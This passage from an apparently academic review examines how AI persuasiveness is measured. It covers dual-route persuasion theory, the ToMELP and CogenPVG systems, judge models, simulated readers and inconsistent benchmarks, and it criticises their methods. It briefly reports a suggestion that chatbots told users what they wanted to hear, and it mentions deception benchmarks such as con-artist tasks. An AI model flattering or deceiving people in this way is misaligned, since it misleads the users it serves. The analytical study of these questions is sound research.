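In *CogenPVG*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the ELM to design a system that makes persuasive videos from a topic and a position. The system develops arguments, plans a storyboard, creates the images and sound, and then adds on-screen text. At each of these four stages, one AI model produces a draft and another, the critic, sends it back with comments.

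The researchers assigned the argument stage to the central route. The critic at that stage checks viewpoints and evidence against a list of critical-thinking standards, including relevance, accuracy, sufficiency and logic. They assigned the other three stages to the peripheral route, reasoning that people favour messages that are easy to take in and stir their emotions. The critics at these stages check, for example, whether the storyboard divides the material into manageable segments, whether the voice sounds natural and whether the music suits the mood.

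Thirty-six people compared the resulting videos with those from five other systems, two of which were reduced versions of CogenPVG. They found CogenPVG's video more persuasive in 49% to 79% of comparisons, depending on the other system, and less persuasive in 9% to 22%. Viewers' agreement with the position rose by an average of 0.60 points on a five-point scale after CogenPVG's videos, compared with 0.13 to 0.44 for the other systems. The researchers then removed some of the critics to find out what each route contributed. The table gives average persuasiveness ratings, from 1 to 5, by people and by the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

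| Critics in use | People | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.76 | 4.80 |
| None | 3.57 | 4.67 |
| Presentation only | 3.42 | 4.75 |
| Arguments only | 3.17 | 4.68 |

Viewers rated the versions with critics for only one route below the version with no critics. The judge model ranked the version with no critics last, so a team that relied on the judge model would have concluded that each set of critics helped on its own.

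Xiao and colleagues infer that the two routes need to be in balance, and that emphasising one can interfere with the other. The ELM suggests another explanation, because how easy a message is to understand affects people's *ability* to think about it. A critic that makes a video easier to follow may help viewers weigh its arguments. Viewers' ratings of argument quality fit this explanation. They fell from 3.54 to 3.24 when the researchers removed only the presentation critics, about as much as when they removed only the argument critic. The "peripheral" stages may therefore have contributed to central processing. The study cannot settle this, because the researchers assigned routes to stages of production and did not examine how viewers thought.

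### The conversations behind ToMELP

*ToMELP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making the route an experimental condition. It tests whether a language model can infer what a person believes, wants and intends, an ability psychologists call *theory of mind*, and then use those inferences to persuade the person by a specified route.

*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which a later benchmark builds on, tests a model with multiple-choice questions about 525 conversations. The model does not try to persuade anyone itself. In one conversation, Bob wants Alice to join him on a tour of a botanical garden, and Alice would rather go shopping. The model has to say at each point how likely Alice is to come, what each of them believes about the other's attitude, and what Bob intends by a remark. It also has to predict Bob's next strategy and judge whether it will work.

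Yu and colleagues used the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence for the questions about Bob's intentions. People tend to return favours (reciprocity), want what is rare (scarcity), do what others do (consensus, or social proof), defer to experts (authority), act in line with earlier commitments (consistency) and agree with people they like (liking). GPT-4o chose the persuader's intention correctly 46% of the time, compared with 78% for people and 17% for random guessing. First Look's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an outline for a communication textbook, lists the same six principles as peripheral cues. ToMELP uses all of them except consistency for its peripheral condition.

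The conversations between Bob and Alice come from DailyPersuasion, a collection that *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes as synthetic dialogues between GPT-powered agents. The person being persuaded typically accepts the proposal or at least agrees to consider it. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* found too few examples of failed persuasion in the collection, so it generated more. *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind* (2025) also reports that DailyPersuasion has problems with consistency. A strategy's success in these dialogues reflects a language model's prediction of how the other person would respond rather than a real person's response.

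A newer benchmark, *PerSo* (2026), avoids part of this problem by using real people's reactions. Its conversations come from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. A language model still produces the labels, using the poster's next reply to determine what the poster believed, felt and intended. However, *PerSo* tests only whether a model can recognise mental states, and has no separate conditions for the two routes.

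### One conversation in two versions

Wang and colleagues took several *dialogue states* from each of ToMELP's 473 scenes, for a total of 1,829. Each state is the conversation up to a certain turn. They made two records of every state, both with the same conversation, four candidate strategies and labels for what each person believes, wants and intends. The central record adds six facts and three counterpoints, which are answers to likely objections. The peripheral record adds five phrases, one each for authority, social proof, liking, reciprocity and scarcity. GPT-4o drafted most of this material under rules set by research assistants, and nine assistants, all master's students in computer science, checked and revised every record.

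In the main example, someone tells John that he should study online privacy before a job interview because it will make him stand out. John replies that he is not sure how relevant privacy is, since he is focused on improving digital infrastructure. The candidate strategies are to illustrate privacy risks, build rapport, explain rural challenges or suggest reliable sources. The correct answer in the benchmark is "explain rural challenges". The table paraphrases some of the material for the reply.

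| Record | Label | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Fact | Secure the most important accounts first and check that each change works |
| Central | Counterpoint | If that is disruptive, propose a short trial |
| Peripheral | Authority | A solid rule is to choose a next step specific enough to do today |
| Peripheral | Social proof | Many people find it easier to set one small milestone |
| Peripheral | Liking | Hesitation makes sense, because privacy can seem a bigger subject than it is |
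| Peripheral | Reciprocity | An offer to draft a quick plan that John can adjust |
| Peripheral | Scarcity | Starting early avoids a rushed decision later |

A central reply should build a case from the facts, answer an objection, and cite each item by its number. A peripheral reply might tell John that his doubts are understandable, mention that many people begin with one small step, and offer to draft a plan. It should not contain a long chain of evidence.

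The model also receives a description of the person it is addressing, who is either analytic and wants evidence or short of time and relies on cues. These two personas and the two routes give four conditions for every dialogue state.

In each condition, the model infers both people's beliefs, desires and intentions from the conversation and the persona, picks one of the four strategies, and writes a reply using the specified route. The researchers ran the writing step with two prompts, one of which included the inferred mental states, to see whether they helped.

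Finally, a judge model rates how likely the reply is to bring the person closer to accepting the suggestion, as 0 (unlikely), 1 (somewhat likely) or 2 (very likely). It also classifies the reply by the route it mainly follows and checks whether this matches the intended route. For central-route replies, it rates the evidence from 0 to 2 on relevance, credibility, sufficiency, coherence and specificity, and the average is the evidence score. In a separate step, it rates from 0 to 2 how well the reply fits the inferred mental states.

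### What the five models scored

In each cell of this table, the left number is the score without the inferred mental states in the prompt, and the right number is the score with them.

| Model | Attitude shift (0–2) | Route match (0–1) | Evidence quality (0–2) | Fit to mental states (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 → 0.43 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.95 → 1.04 | 0.98 → 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.09 → 1.10 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.73 | 1.17 → 1.40 |
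| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.93 → 1.07 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 1.23 → 1.32 | 1.42 → 1.63 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.81 → 0.80 | 1.25 → 1.25 | 1.51 → 1.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 → 0.60 | 0.68 → 0.77 | 1.29 → 1.42 | 1.36 → 1.59 |

Including the mental states raised every model's attitude score, though Qwen2.5 7B's rose by only 0.01. Wang and colleagues found that the gains were more consistent in the peripheral condition. They argue that a peripheral reply mostly needs to suit the person, so knowing the person helps directly, whereas a central reply also needs a well-organised argument. The evidence scores are compatible with this explanation, as they rose for three models, stayed the same for ChatGPT-5.2 and fell for Qwen2.5 7B.

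The attitude scores bear little relation to the evidence scores. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best evidence with either prompt but the second-lowest attitude scores, while Qwen2.5 7B had the worst evidence and attitude scores close to the top. A formatting rule may explain some of the differences in attitude scores. When the researchers' program could not extract a valid answer, it recorded an attitude shift of zero, as if the model had failed to persuade.

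The researchers also added flawed sentences to the replies and measured retention, the fraction of the attitude score that remained. A reply whose score fell from 2 to 1 had a retention of 0.5. Adding a plausible but incorrect rationale did the most damage. Average retention then fell between 0.30 and 0.42 for replies written without the mental states, and between 0.37 and 0.52 for those written with them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mental states keep a reply directed at its goal.

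### Better fit and drift between routes

The researchers were particularly interested in *substitution*, the share of replies in the central condition that the judge model classified as peripheral. If 20 of 100 replies that should have argued from evidence relied mainly on cues, the rate would be 0.20. Substitution did not consistently fall when the prompt included the reader's mental states, even though all five models' replies then fitted those states better.

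Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can fit its reply to a person by making it warmer and easier to accept, and that this may displace the argument. In John's case, a model that infers he wants a simple checklist might reassure him and offer one without explaining why privacy matters for infrastructure. They describe the pattern as a trade-off between effectiveness and control, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. Substitution did not fall consistently, but that does not mean that better fit causes it to rise.

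The design may also produce some of the drift. In half of the central conditions, the model has to use facts and counterpoints to persuade someone who is short of time and relies on cues. A reply that suits this person better will tend to contain less evidence. Petty and Cacioppo would expect cues to work well on such a reader, so a model that switches to cues is applying the theory correctly, but ToMELP counts the switch as an error. If this explanation is right, substitution should be concentrated in replies to the hurried persona.

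The judge model's labels for routes are also inconsistent. It labelled both the route of each reply and whether the reply matched the intended route, and these labels should agree. For Claude Sonnet 4 without the mental states in the prompt, it labelled 91% of replies as following the intended route but only 68% as matching it. At least 23% of replies therefore received contradictory labels. When the prompt included the mental states, the first figure fell to 83% and the second rose to 77%, so Claude's control over the route worsened by the first measure and improved by the second.

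### Routes belong to readers

The main theoretical problem with ToMELP is that it assigns routes to texts, whereas in the ELM the route depends on the reader. If John is tired, the central reply may persuade him by the peripheral route, because its six numbered facts impress him by their number alone, which *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* lists as a peripheral cue. If he is reading carefully, the peripheral reply may persuade him by the central route, because he considers its "scarcity" phrase, that starting early avoids a rushed decision, and finds it a good reason to start.

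The materials make this problem worse, because many of the "facts" are advice. "Secure the most important accounts first" is an instruction, so it cannot be true or false, and it does not address whether privacy is relevant to John's interview, which was the point he raised. The "authority" phrase names no authority and is similar advice, so the two records differ less than their labels suggest. The best argument in the researchers' example replies is that people in rural areas will not use new internet connections they do not trust, and that a single data leak can destroy that trust. This argument does address John's point, but it is not among the facts and counterpoints the researchers show for this conversation.

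ToMELP also has no condition with weak arguments, so it cannot be used for the standard test of whether argument strength matters more to involved readers. Its two personas could stand in for high and low involvement, but the researchers meant all the material in the central records to be good. The incorrect rationales in the robustness test come closest to weak arguments. In John's case, though, the added sentence is that too much attention to privacy puts people off new services, which partly contradicts the reply's own advice. A lower score afterwards therefore does not show that anyone noticed poor reasoning for the original conclusion.

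Even with a weak-argument condition, the scores would come from a judge model that reads a description of the persona. If the persona is described as relying on cues, a prediction that cues will sway them just repeats the description. The judge may not even make that prediction consistently. One of the researchers' charts shows the gap between the two personas' scores but doesn't specify which score it compares. When models received the mental states and used the peripheral route, Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.62 higher with the analytic persona than with the hurried one, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.64 higher. If these are attitude scores, the judge predicted that cues would work better on the more careful reader, the opposite of the ELM's prediction.

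An experiment with human participants casts doubt on another assumption behind ToMELP, that effective persuasion depends on working out what the other person thinks. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), persuaders tried to get a target to choose a particular policy proposal. In one condition, they had to ask the target questions to find out what it knew and valued. When the target was a program that chose strictly according to fixed values, OpenAI's o3 model succeeded 6% of the time in this condition, no better than revealing information at random, while human persuaders succeeded 29% of the time. When the targets were people with their own values, o3 succeeded 43% of the time and human persuaders 37%, a difference that could be due to chance, even though o3 asked only 0.6 questions per game about what these targets knew or wanted.

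Telling o3 what its targets knew and valued raised its success to 94% across 18 games, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. Inferring people's mental states thus seems unnecessary for persuading them, though information about those states may help. The researchers note that the ELM describes how the *target* processes a message, and suggest that human persuaders might do better than o3 with more reflective targets. Testing this would require varying how much the targets think, which is impossible in a benchmark without readers.

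### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the judge model against people, and that its preferences may affect the scores. They did measure agreement between two human annotators on whether phrases in the peripheral records had the right labels, such as authority or scarcity. Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This result does not show whether a reply would persuade anyone or whether the judge model scores persuasiveness accurately.

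Elsewhere in the paper, "ER" stands for the persuader and "EE" for the person being persuaded, but the published prompt for the judge calls the audience ER and asks whether EE's reply will persuade ER. If the judge received the conversation with the original labels, it may sometimes have confused who was persuading whom.

The researchers defend using a judge model mainly on grounds of scale. With 1,829 dialogue states, two routes, two personas, two prompts and five models, a full run produces 73,160 replies before the robustness tests. Having three people rate each reply, as in Anthropic's 2024 study, would require almost 220,000 ratings, and a developer would need new ones for every new model. A judge model can score the replies cheaply and apply the same instructions to all of them.

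Their other defence is to compare pairs of replies. The conversation, the strategies and the judge stay the same while only the route or the prompt changes, so a bias that affects both replies equally, such as scoring every reply too high, will not distort the comparison. The defence fails if the judge favours something that the change itself introduces. Suppose including the mental states makes replies warmer, and the judge overestimates how much warmth persuades people. The attitude score would rise even if readers were no more convinced, and scoring more replies would only make the wrong result look more certain.

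The pairing is better suited to measuring how well a model follows instructions. ToMELP can show whether a model uses the evidence it receives, answers objections, and avoids relying on flattery or popularity when told to use evidence. A program can check some of this without a judge model, because central replies cite their material by number. Such control is useful in itself. For example, the developer of a health chatbot might want it to explain the evidence for a vaccine even to patients who would accept "most people have it" as a reason.

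To find out whether patients then think about the evidence, researchers would have to show them the replies. The paired records would be a reasonable starting point. The experiment would need facts relevant to the person's question, a matching set of poor reasons for the same advice, and readers who differ in how much the advice matters to them.

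## Scoring texts by technique and with simulated readers

Experiments with readers are expensive, so many researchers score persuasion without measuring anyone's attitude. Some label the persuasive techniques in a text. Others compare two versions of a text, or have a language model judge the text or simulate a reader. The ELM and the HSM describe how readers process a message, so they are hard to test with these methods, which don't involve observing readers.

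### Technique labels

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in everyday chats where nobody had asked the chatbot to persuade. They took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects, turned each into a one-sentence question, and used the questions to start 6,000 simulated conversations. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave the answers, and a language model wrote the user's side in one of 15 styles, such as arguing back or venting. For comparison, they told the chatbots in some conversations to be as persuasive as possible.

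Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five chatbots, labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques. It also labelled 372 of the most upvoted human replies to the original posts. The table gives the share of replies that contained each technique when the chatbots were not instructed to persuade.

| | Chatbots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Any technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
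| Framing | 34.3% | 4.9% |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | 10.5% |

Human replies appealed to negative emotions more often than chatbot replies did, by 10 percentage points, and cited the experience of non-experts more often, by 8 points. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that chatbot replies are closer to the central route and human replies closer to the peripheral route.

The labels support only the narrower conclusion that chatbots offer more reasoning and figures than popular Reddit replies do. Logic also appeared in more than a third of the human replies that used any technique. Framing, the chatbots' second most common technique, changes how information is presented but adds no information. The labels are also less reliable for rare techniques. Two human annotators agreed well on chatbot replies when the researchers pooled all the labels (a kappa of 0.85), but less well when each technique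 counted equally (0.60).

The presence of logic and evidence in a text does not show that readers weighed them, as with ToMELP's replies. In Poungpeth and colleagues' opening example, a student says that depression is making it hard to finish assignments. The chatbot replies that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%. The researchers class the first statement as social proof and the second as evidence. The chatbot then suggests asking the university about mental health accommodations. The student might follow this advice simply because the reply is full of figures. If she thought about the 40% rise, she might notice that it is no reason to expect the accommodations to help. The researchers caution that a message containing a technique is not necessarily persuasive.

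When the researchers told the chatbots to persuade, the share of replies containing logical appeals rose to 77%, while the share inviting reflection fell from about 21% to 4%. Counting only logical appeals would have suggested a move towards the central route, even though the chatbots gave less encouragement to think the arguments over.

### Predicting success from a text's features

Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, consider the ELM and the HSM too descriptive to predict whether a particular message will succeed. They tried to predict which replies succeed on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that *PerSo* also uses, where the author of a post awards a delta symbol to replies that change their mind. Given a successful and an unsuccessful reply to the same post, three language models picked the successful one 57% to 65%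 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then had the same models rate each reply on eight qualities, including how interesting, positive, truthful and shareable it was. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict success from these ratings. Accuracy rose to between 73% and 82%. Ratings of influence, interest and shareability were among the most useful predictors, and ratings of truthfulness were among the least useful.

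Interest may make people process a message more deeply, as Hoang and colleagues suggest, but people may also accept an interesting claim without examining it, and the study measured only whether the poster awarded a delta. One of the eight qualities, how effectively a reply influences the reader, is almost the same as the outcome. Nobody compared the ratings with human ratings. The models also rated both replies in a pair together, so if anything in the prompt, such as the order of the replies, revealed which had succeeded, the ratings would have reflected that. This is worth checking because one model's accuracy rose so much, from 57% to 82%.

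### Routes and manipulation

Kong (2025) proposes separating acceptable from harmful influence by the kind of processing each relies on. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, a dissertation proposal, assumes that manipulation relies on the HSM's heuristic processing and rational persuasion on systematic processing. Kong plans to label about 1,000 ChangeMyView comments of each kind and test whether language models can tell them apart.

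The invented cases below show that a message's honesty can vary independently of how people process it. The assumption has some appeal because a message that works only on people who do not think about it seems to bypass their reason.

| | Patient relies on a rule of thumb | Patient examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | She takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it | She reads accurate trial results and finds them convincing |
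| Deceptive | She takes it because an actor is posing as a doctor | She reads invented trial results and finds no flaw |

The label "evidence" would fit both the accurate trial results and the invented ones. Kong quotes a definition of manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. To decide whether a message fits that definition, we would need to know what the persuader intended and concealed, and how the reader thought. In the HSM, rules of thumb are the normal way to save effort, so a test that equated them with manipulation would misclassify a lot of reasonable trust.

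*DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polling, a process that many people accept as fair, as its standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their views on policy proposals, read balanced briefing material, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree, and state their views again. The study took the results of four American polls covering 65 proposals, then measured how the opinions of 4,088 people changed after a conversation with one of six models, which had only minimal instructions to act as a discussion partner.

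Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations, for questions about both US policy (*p* = 0.02) and chatbots (*p* = 0.01). The control group, which chatted about travel, showed no such association. However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls but not in the conversations. The researchers suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this.

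The benchmark compares only changes in opinion, although its standard comes from a process of deliberation. A chatbot that deceived people into the opinions they would have reached by deliberating would score well, and one that gave them better information than the poll's briefing might score badly. The researchers acknowledge that similar changes can have different causes, and they advise against training models to match the polls. The comparison is more useful for finding proposals on which a model's influence differs sharply from the poll's, so that someone can read those conversations.

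### Comparing two texts

Two benchmarks from 2024 score a text by comparing it with a similar one. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) introduced Persuasive-Pairs, a dataset of 2,697 pairs. Each pair contains a short text, such as a clickbait headline or an excerpt from a presidential debate, and a language model's rewrite of it to sound more or less persuasive. Three people chose the version with more persuasive language in each pair and said whether it had marginally, moderately or heavily more. The researchers coded these answers as 1, 2 or 3, positive for one version and negative for the other, and averaged them, so answers of 3, 1 and −1 give a score of 1. They trained a small model to predict the scores so that they could test new language models without recruiting more people. Its predictions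 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, compared with 0.39 for a prediction from text length alone.

Pauli and colleagues state that they measured a style of writing, not whether it persuades anyone. Their annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 (a measure similar to Cohen's kappa). The agreement was partly due to quality control, in which the researchers repeated batches where annotators had agreed too little. The method worked worst on texts from ChangeMyView. When models tried to make those texts more persuasive, the annotators' choices matched the models' instructions no better than chance.

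Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, used people's behaviour instead of ratings. Their PersuasionBench contains about 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets, one of which received more likes. In most pairs, the same company account posted both tweets within 45 days, so they had roughly the same audience and differ mainly in content. GPT-4 picked the tweet with more likes about 53% of the time and GPT-4o about 57%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on tweets from the same collection reached about 80%.

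A like is weak evidence of attitude change, since people who like a company's tweets may already be fond of its products. PersuasionBench also doesn't account for differences between readers. Keeping the audience and period constant is a sensible way to isolate the effect of wording, but according to the ELM, that effect depends on the reader and the situation. In the 1981 exam experiment, students with little at stake agreed more with weak arguments from an expert source (0.25) than with strong arguments from a non-expert source (−0.12). Among students whom the exam would affect, the weak arguments scored −0.38 and the strong ones 0.61. A benchmark that averaged the two groups would rank the strong arguments first, at 0.245 against −0.065, and its scores would not show that this ranking was wrong for half of the audience.

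The conversational benchmark *Ψ-Bench* (2026) builds on this work by testing whether a model can adapt its persuasion to a particular person. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reuses the Persuasive-Pairs scoring model in a comparison of nine automated methods. Most newer methods use a language model to judge a text or respond to it, so their value depends on how well such models predict human responses.

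### Judge models compared with people

In 2024, Anthropic tried to automate its human study by having models generate claims and arguments, then measuring shifts in the models' views. The resulting scores correlated poorly with human judgements. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a LessWrong forum post, called this good news on its face, arguing that selecting messages, rather than producing many of them, is crucial to automated persuasion. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) argued that the only reliable measure of persuasiveness is attitude change in real people.

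Language models have improved greatly since then, but the evidence on newer judge models is mixed. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on 3,016 pairs of ChangeMyView replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Each model received one reply at a time and answered, in the role of the post's author, whether the reply had changed the author's view.

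GPT-5.5 agreed with the human outcome most often, in 58.9% of cases. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 50%, and Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.589 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.178.$$

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest kappa, at 0.079. Some models accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many, but they agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with people. Averaging the verdicts of several models would therefore not remove the errors they share.

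The models also responded to different features of the text than real posters did. Posters were more likely to award a delta to a reply whose vocabulary differed from their own, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident wording made posters more likely to change their minds but had no reliable effect on the models. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A developer who trained a chatbot to satisfy such a judge could teach it to persuade language models instead of people. The scores also depend on the prompt. All eight models became harder to persuade when Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster.

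These results probably understate what a judge model could do with better data. A reply may have no delta because the poster never read it, and the model is given no information about the poster beyond the post, so even a perfect judge of arguments would make mistakes.

*Ψ-Bench* reports a more favourable result from the same kind of forum, where judge scores distinguished well between replies that changed a user's view and replies that did not. It measures this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Because ROC-AUC depends only on how the replies rank, it does not penalise a judge for being too strict or too lenient overall. If the comparison mixes replies to different posts, a judge can also achieve a higher ROC-AUC by recognising posters who are easy to persuade. Chen and colleagues' pairs remove that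 advantage, so their accuracy of 59% is a better guide to how well a judge can tell which of two messages would persuade a given person.

Judge models do better at predicting which text people will *call* persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge model chose the same argument as the majority of annotators 72% of the time. On average, about 65% of annotators sided with the majority, which is the fairer human baseline. *STATe-of-Thoughts* instead uses the rate at which two annotators agreed with each other, 56%, and presents the gap as a sign that the model outperforms humans. A majority vote is less noisy than an individual's choice and therefore easier to match.

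People disagree a great deal about persuasiveness. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowd-workers' agreement on which debater was more persuasive had an alpha of only 0.19, but their overall ranking of 22 debaters was stable because it averaged many judgements. A judge model may likewise be useful for ranking many texts by perceived persuasiveness even if it often mispredicts individual readers' judgements, though such a ranking may not predict attitude change.

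### Simulated readers

A simulated reader holds a belief, receives a message or takes part in a conversation, and reports a new belief. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use a small Llama model as the simulated reader, even though they cite Anthropic's negative result. They justify the choice with evidence that language models can approximate Bayesian inference, the mathematically consistent way to revise a belief given new evidence.

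Their framework comes from game theory, in which a persuader can influence even a perfectly rational reader by choosing what to disclose. Suppose a resident is 30% confident that a car ban will work and will support it if her confidence reaches 50%. A campaigner commits in advance to a rule for releasing findings, under which her confidence rises to 50% in 60% of cases and falls to zero in the rest. Her average confidence is still 30%, as it must be for a rational reader:

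$$0.6 \times 50\% + 0.4 \times 0\% = 30\%.$$

But she now supports the ban 60% of the time, whereas without any findings she never would.

Forty-five people reviewed 149 transcripts, and their answers indicated that the simulated reader's beliefs generally changed in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This tests whether the changes look plausible, which is an easier test to pass than predicting how a person's own beliefs would change. A simulated reader that is supposed to be rational is also poorly suited to studying cues.

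Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated readers with real people more directly in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. GPT-5 argued against participants' views, and participants rated their agreement again after each message. About half barely changed their ratings, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then gradually returned part of the way to where they started.

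The researchers built a simulated reader with several connected beliefs. If the claim is that social media make people stupid, a supporting belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate points and identifies the beliefs they affect. A program then raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs, depending on how relevant each point is and how strongly this reader responds to logic, emotion or authority. The program updates the connected beliefs to match, and a language model writes the reader's reply.

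A judge model rated how human each set of conversations and belief changes looked, from 0 to 100. It gave the Bayesian reader 81.3, real people 80.0 and a plain language model 64.7. These ratings are weak evidence, because they rely on a language model to recognise human belief change. A direct comparison with participants' beliefs showed a much smaller difference between the two simulated readers. When they started from beliefs similar to a real participant's, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.143 for the Bayesian reader and 0.145 for the plain one. Predicting a participant's beliefs from those of another participant with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. The comparison involved one claim and 76 people, and the researchers describe it as a pilot.

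The two simulated readers differed more clearly when the persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false. Repetition moved the plain language model more than GPT-5's arguments did, by an average of 0.076, whereas it moved the Bayesian reader less than arguments did. In one case the plain model went from 3% to 92% agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet, though GPT-5's arguments had hardly moved it. Hoang and colleagues note that repeating a claim can make people more inclined to believe it, so a small change might be realistic, but not a jump of 89 points.

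The choice of simulated reader also changed the ranking of persuaders. Five of the six persuaders were recent language models, and the sixth only repeated the claim. The sixth ranked second with the plain reader and last with the Bayesian reader. A company that tested its models only on the plain reader might conclude that most of them were less persuasive than simply repeating the claim.

The Bayesian reader does not fit all of the human data. One of the simulator's three reader types responds only to appeals to credibility, yet people changed their views slightly less when the persuader relied more on such appeals, both in the researchers' own experiment and in a larger set of earlier debates. This correlation does not prove that credibility appeals backfire, but it gives no support for that type of reader.

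### Nine methods on the same models

If automated methods measure the same ability, they should rank models in a similar order. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested this by running nine published methods on fifteen models. Some tasks required open argument, such as persuading a simulated person to eat less meat. Others required deception, such as convincing a language model of a false claim or playing a con artist who asks for money.

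The average rank correlation between the methods was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This figure covers the eight methods that gave consistent results when the researchers split their test items in half. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Random error cannot explain much of this disagreement. To estimate how well two methods would agree without it, statisticians divide their correlation $\rho$ by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, $r_a$ and $r_b$. With reliabilities of 0.80, the lowest the researchers accepted, the average correlation would rise only to

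$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{r_a r_b}} = \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.80}} \approx 0.31.$$

Some of the disagreement came from refusals. The researchers gave a refused task a score of zero, so a model that declined to play a con artist looked like one that tried and failed. Models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the average agreement by about a quarter. The type of task seemed to matter more than the method of scoring. Methods that tested open argument agreed moderately with one another and mostly gave higher scores to models with greater general ability, while those that tested manipulation agreed neither with these methods nor with one another. This pattern is tentative because there were only eight methods to compare, but it is a good reason not to treat one automated score as a measure of persuasiveness in general.

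### Involvement and distraction

To stand in for people in tests of the ELM, a simulated reader would have to respond more to argument strength when the issue affects it and less when something distracts it. Neither Moore and colleagues nor Cheng and You tested this. Moore and colleagues say their simulator does not aim to model influence by the peripheral route.

The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who counted words such as "I" and "my" in each post as a sign of the author's personal investment. These words did not predict whether real authors changed their minds, but they made models playing the authors more likely to accept a reply. Pronouns are a crude measure of involvement, and the study did not compare strong arguments with weak ones. Still, the result suggests that models respond to signs of personal investment differently from people.

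A better test would use strong and weak arguments that real readers have already told apart. The descriptions of the simulated readers would differ only in whether the proposal will affect them. Unlike ToMELP's personas, these descriptions would not specify how each reader responds to evidence and cues. The topics would have to be new, because a model may have learned the results of the comprehensive-exam experiments from the many texts that describe them. Researchers would then run the same experiment with people and compare the size of the interaction as well as its direction.

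Distraction is harder to simulate. Someone trying to remember a nine-digit number has less attention left for a message, but a language model told that it is distracted still receives every word. It can only predict how a distracted person would respond. Designers could remove parts of the message or make the Bayesian reader less sensitive to evidence, but they would then be setting the effect of distraction themselves. To check whether they had set it correctly, they would have to predict how distracted people respond to new messages and compare the predictions with real readers' responses.

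## Strong arguments or many arguments

A chatbot can put dozens of facts into a ten-minute conversation. The quality of each fact should matter if readers weigh them, but mediocre facts should work almost as well as good ones if readers mostly notice how many there are. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo examined this by varying the number and quality of the arguments students read, and how much the issue mattered to the students.

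Students who relied on rules of thumb agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, took this as support for the idea that such readers assume a long message is a strong one. The quality of the arguments should hardly affect these readers, because people usually have to examine an argument closely to see what is wrong with it. For involved students, the effect of extra arguments depended on how good the arguments were.

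Later evidence is less clear. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports an experiment that also compared nine arguments with three. It raised students' involvement by letting them vote on the questions in their final exam. The arguments were of moderate quality, and neither their number nor the students' involvement had a significant effect of its own on any measure.

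If more arguments persuade readers more, that also does not prove they have stopped thinking, since each good argument gives a careful reader another reason to agree. In Chaiken's first experiment, increasing the number of arguments from two to six had a larger effect on involved students than on the others, though that gap could be due to chance. Adding poor arguments may make good ones less persuasive. A resident who hears that closing the city centre to cars would cut road deaths and clean the air, and then that it would improve tourists' photographs, may end up less convinced than if the speaker had stopped after the first two reasons.

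Researchers who study AI usually count *claims*, statements that someone could check, and call the number in a conversation its claim density. A claim is a smaller unit than the arguments of 1984. A chatbot might support a single argument about road safety with one statistic from each of six cities, which would count as six claims.

### How more claims could persuade

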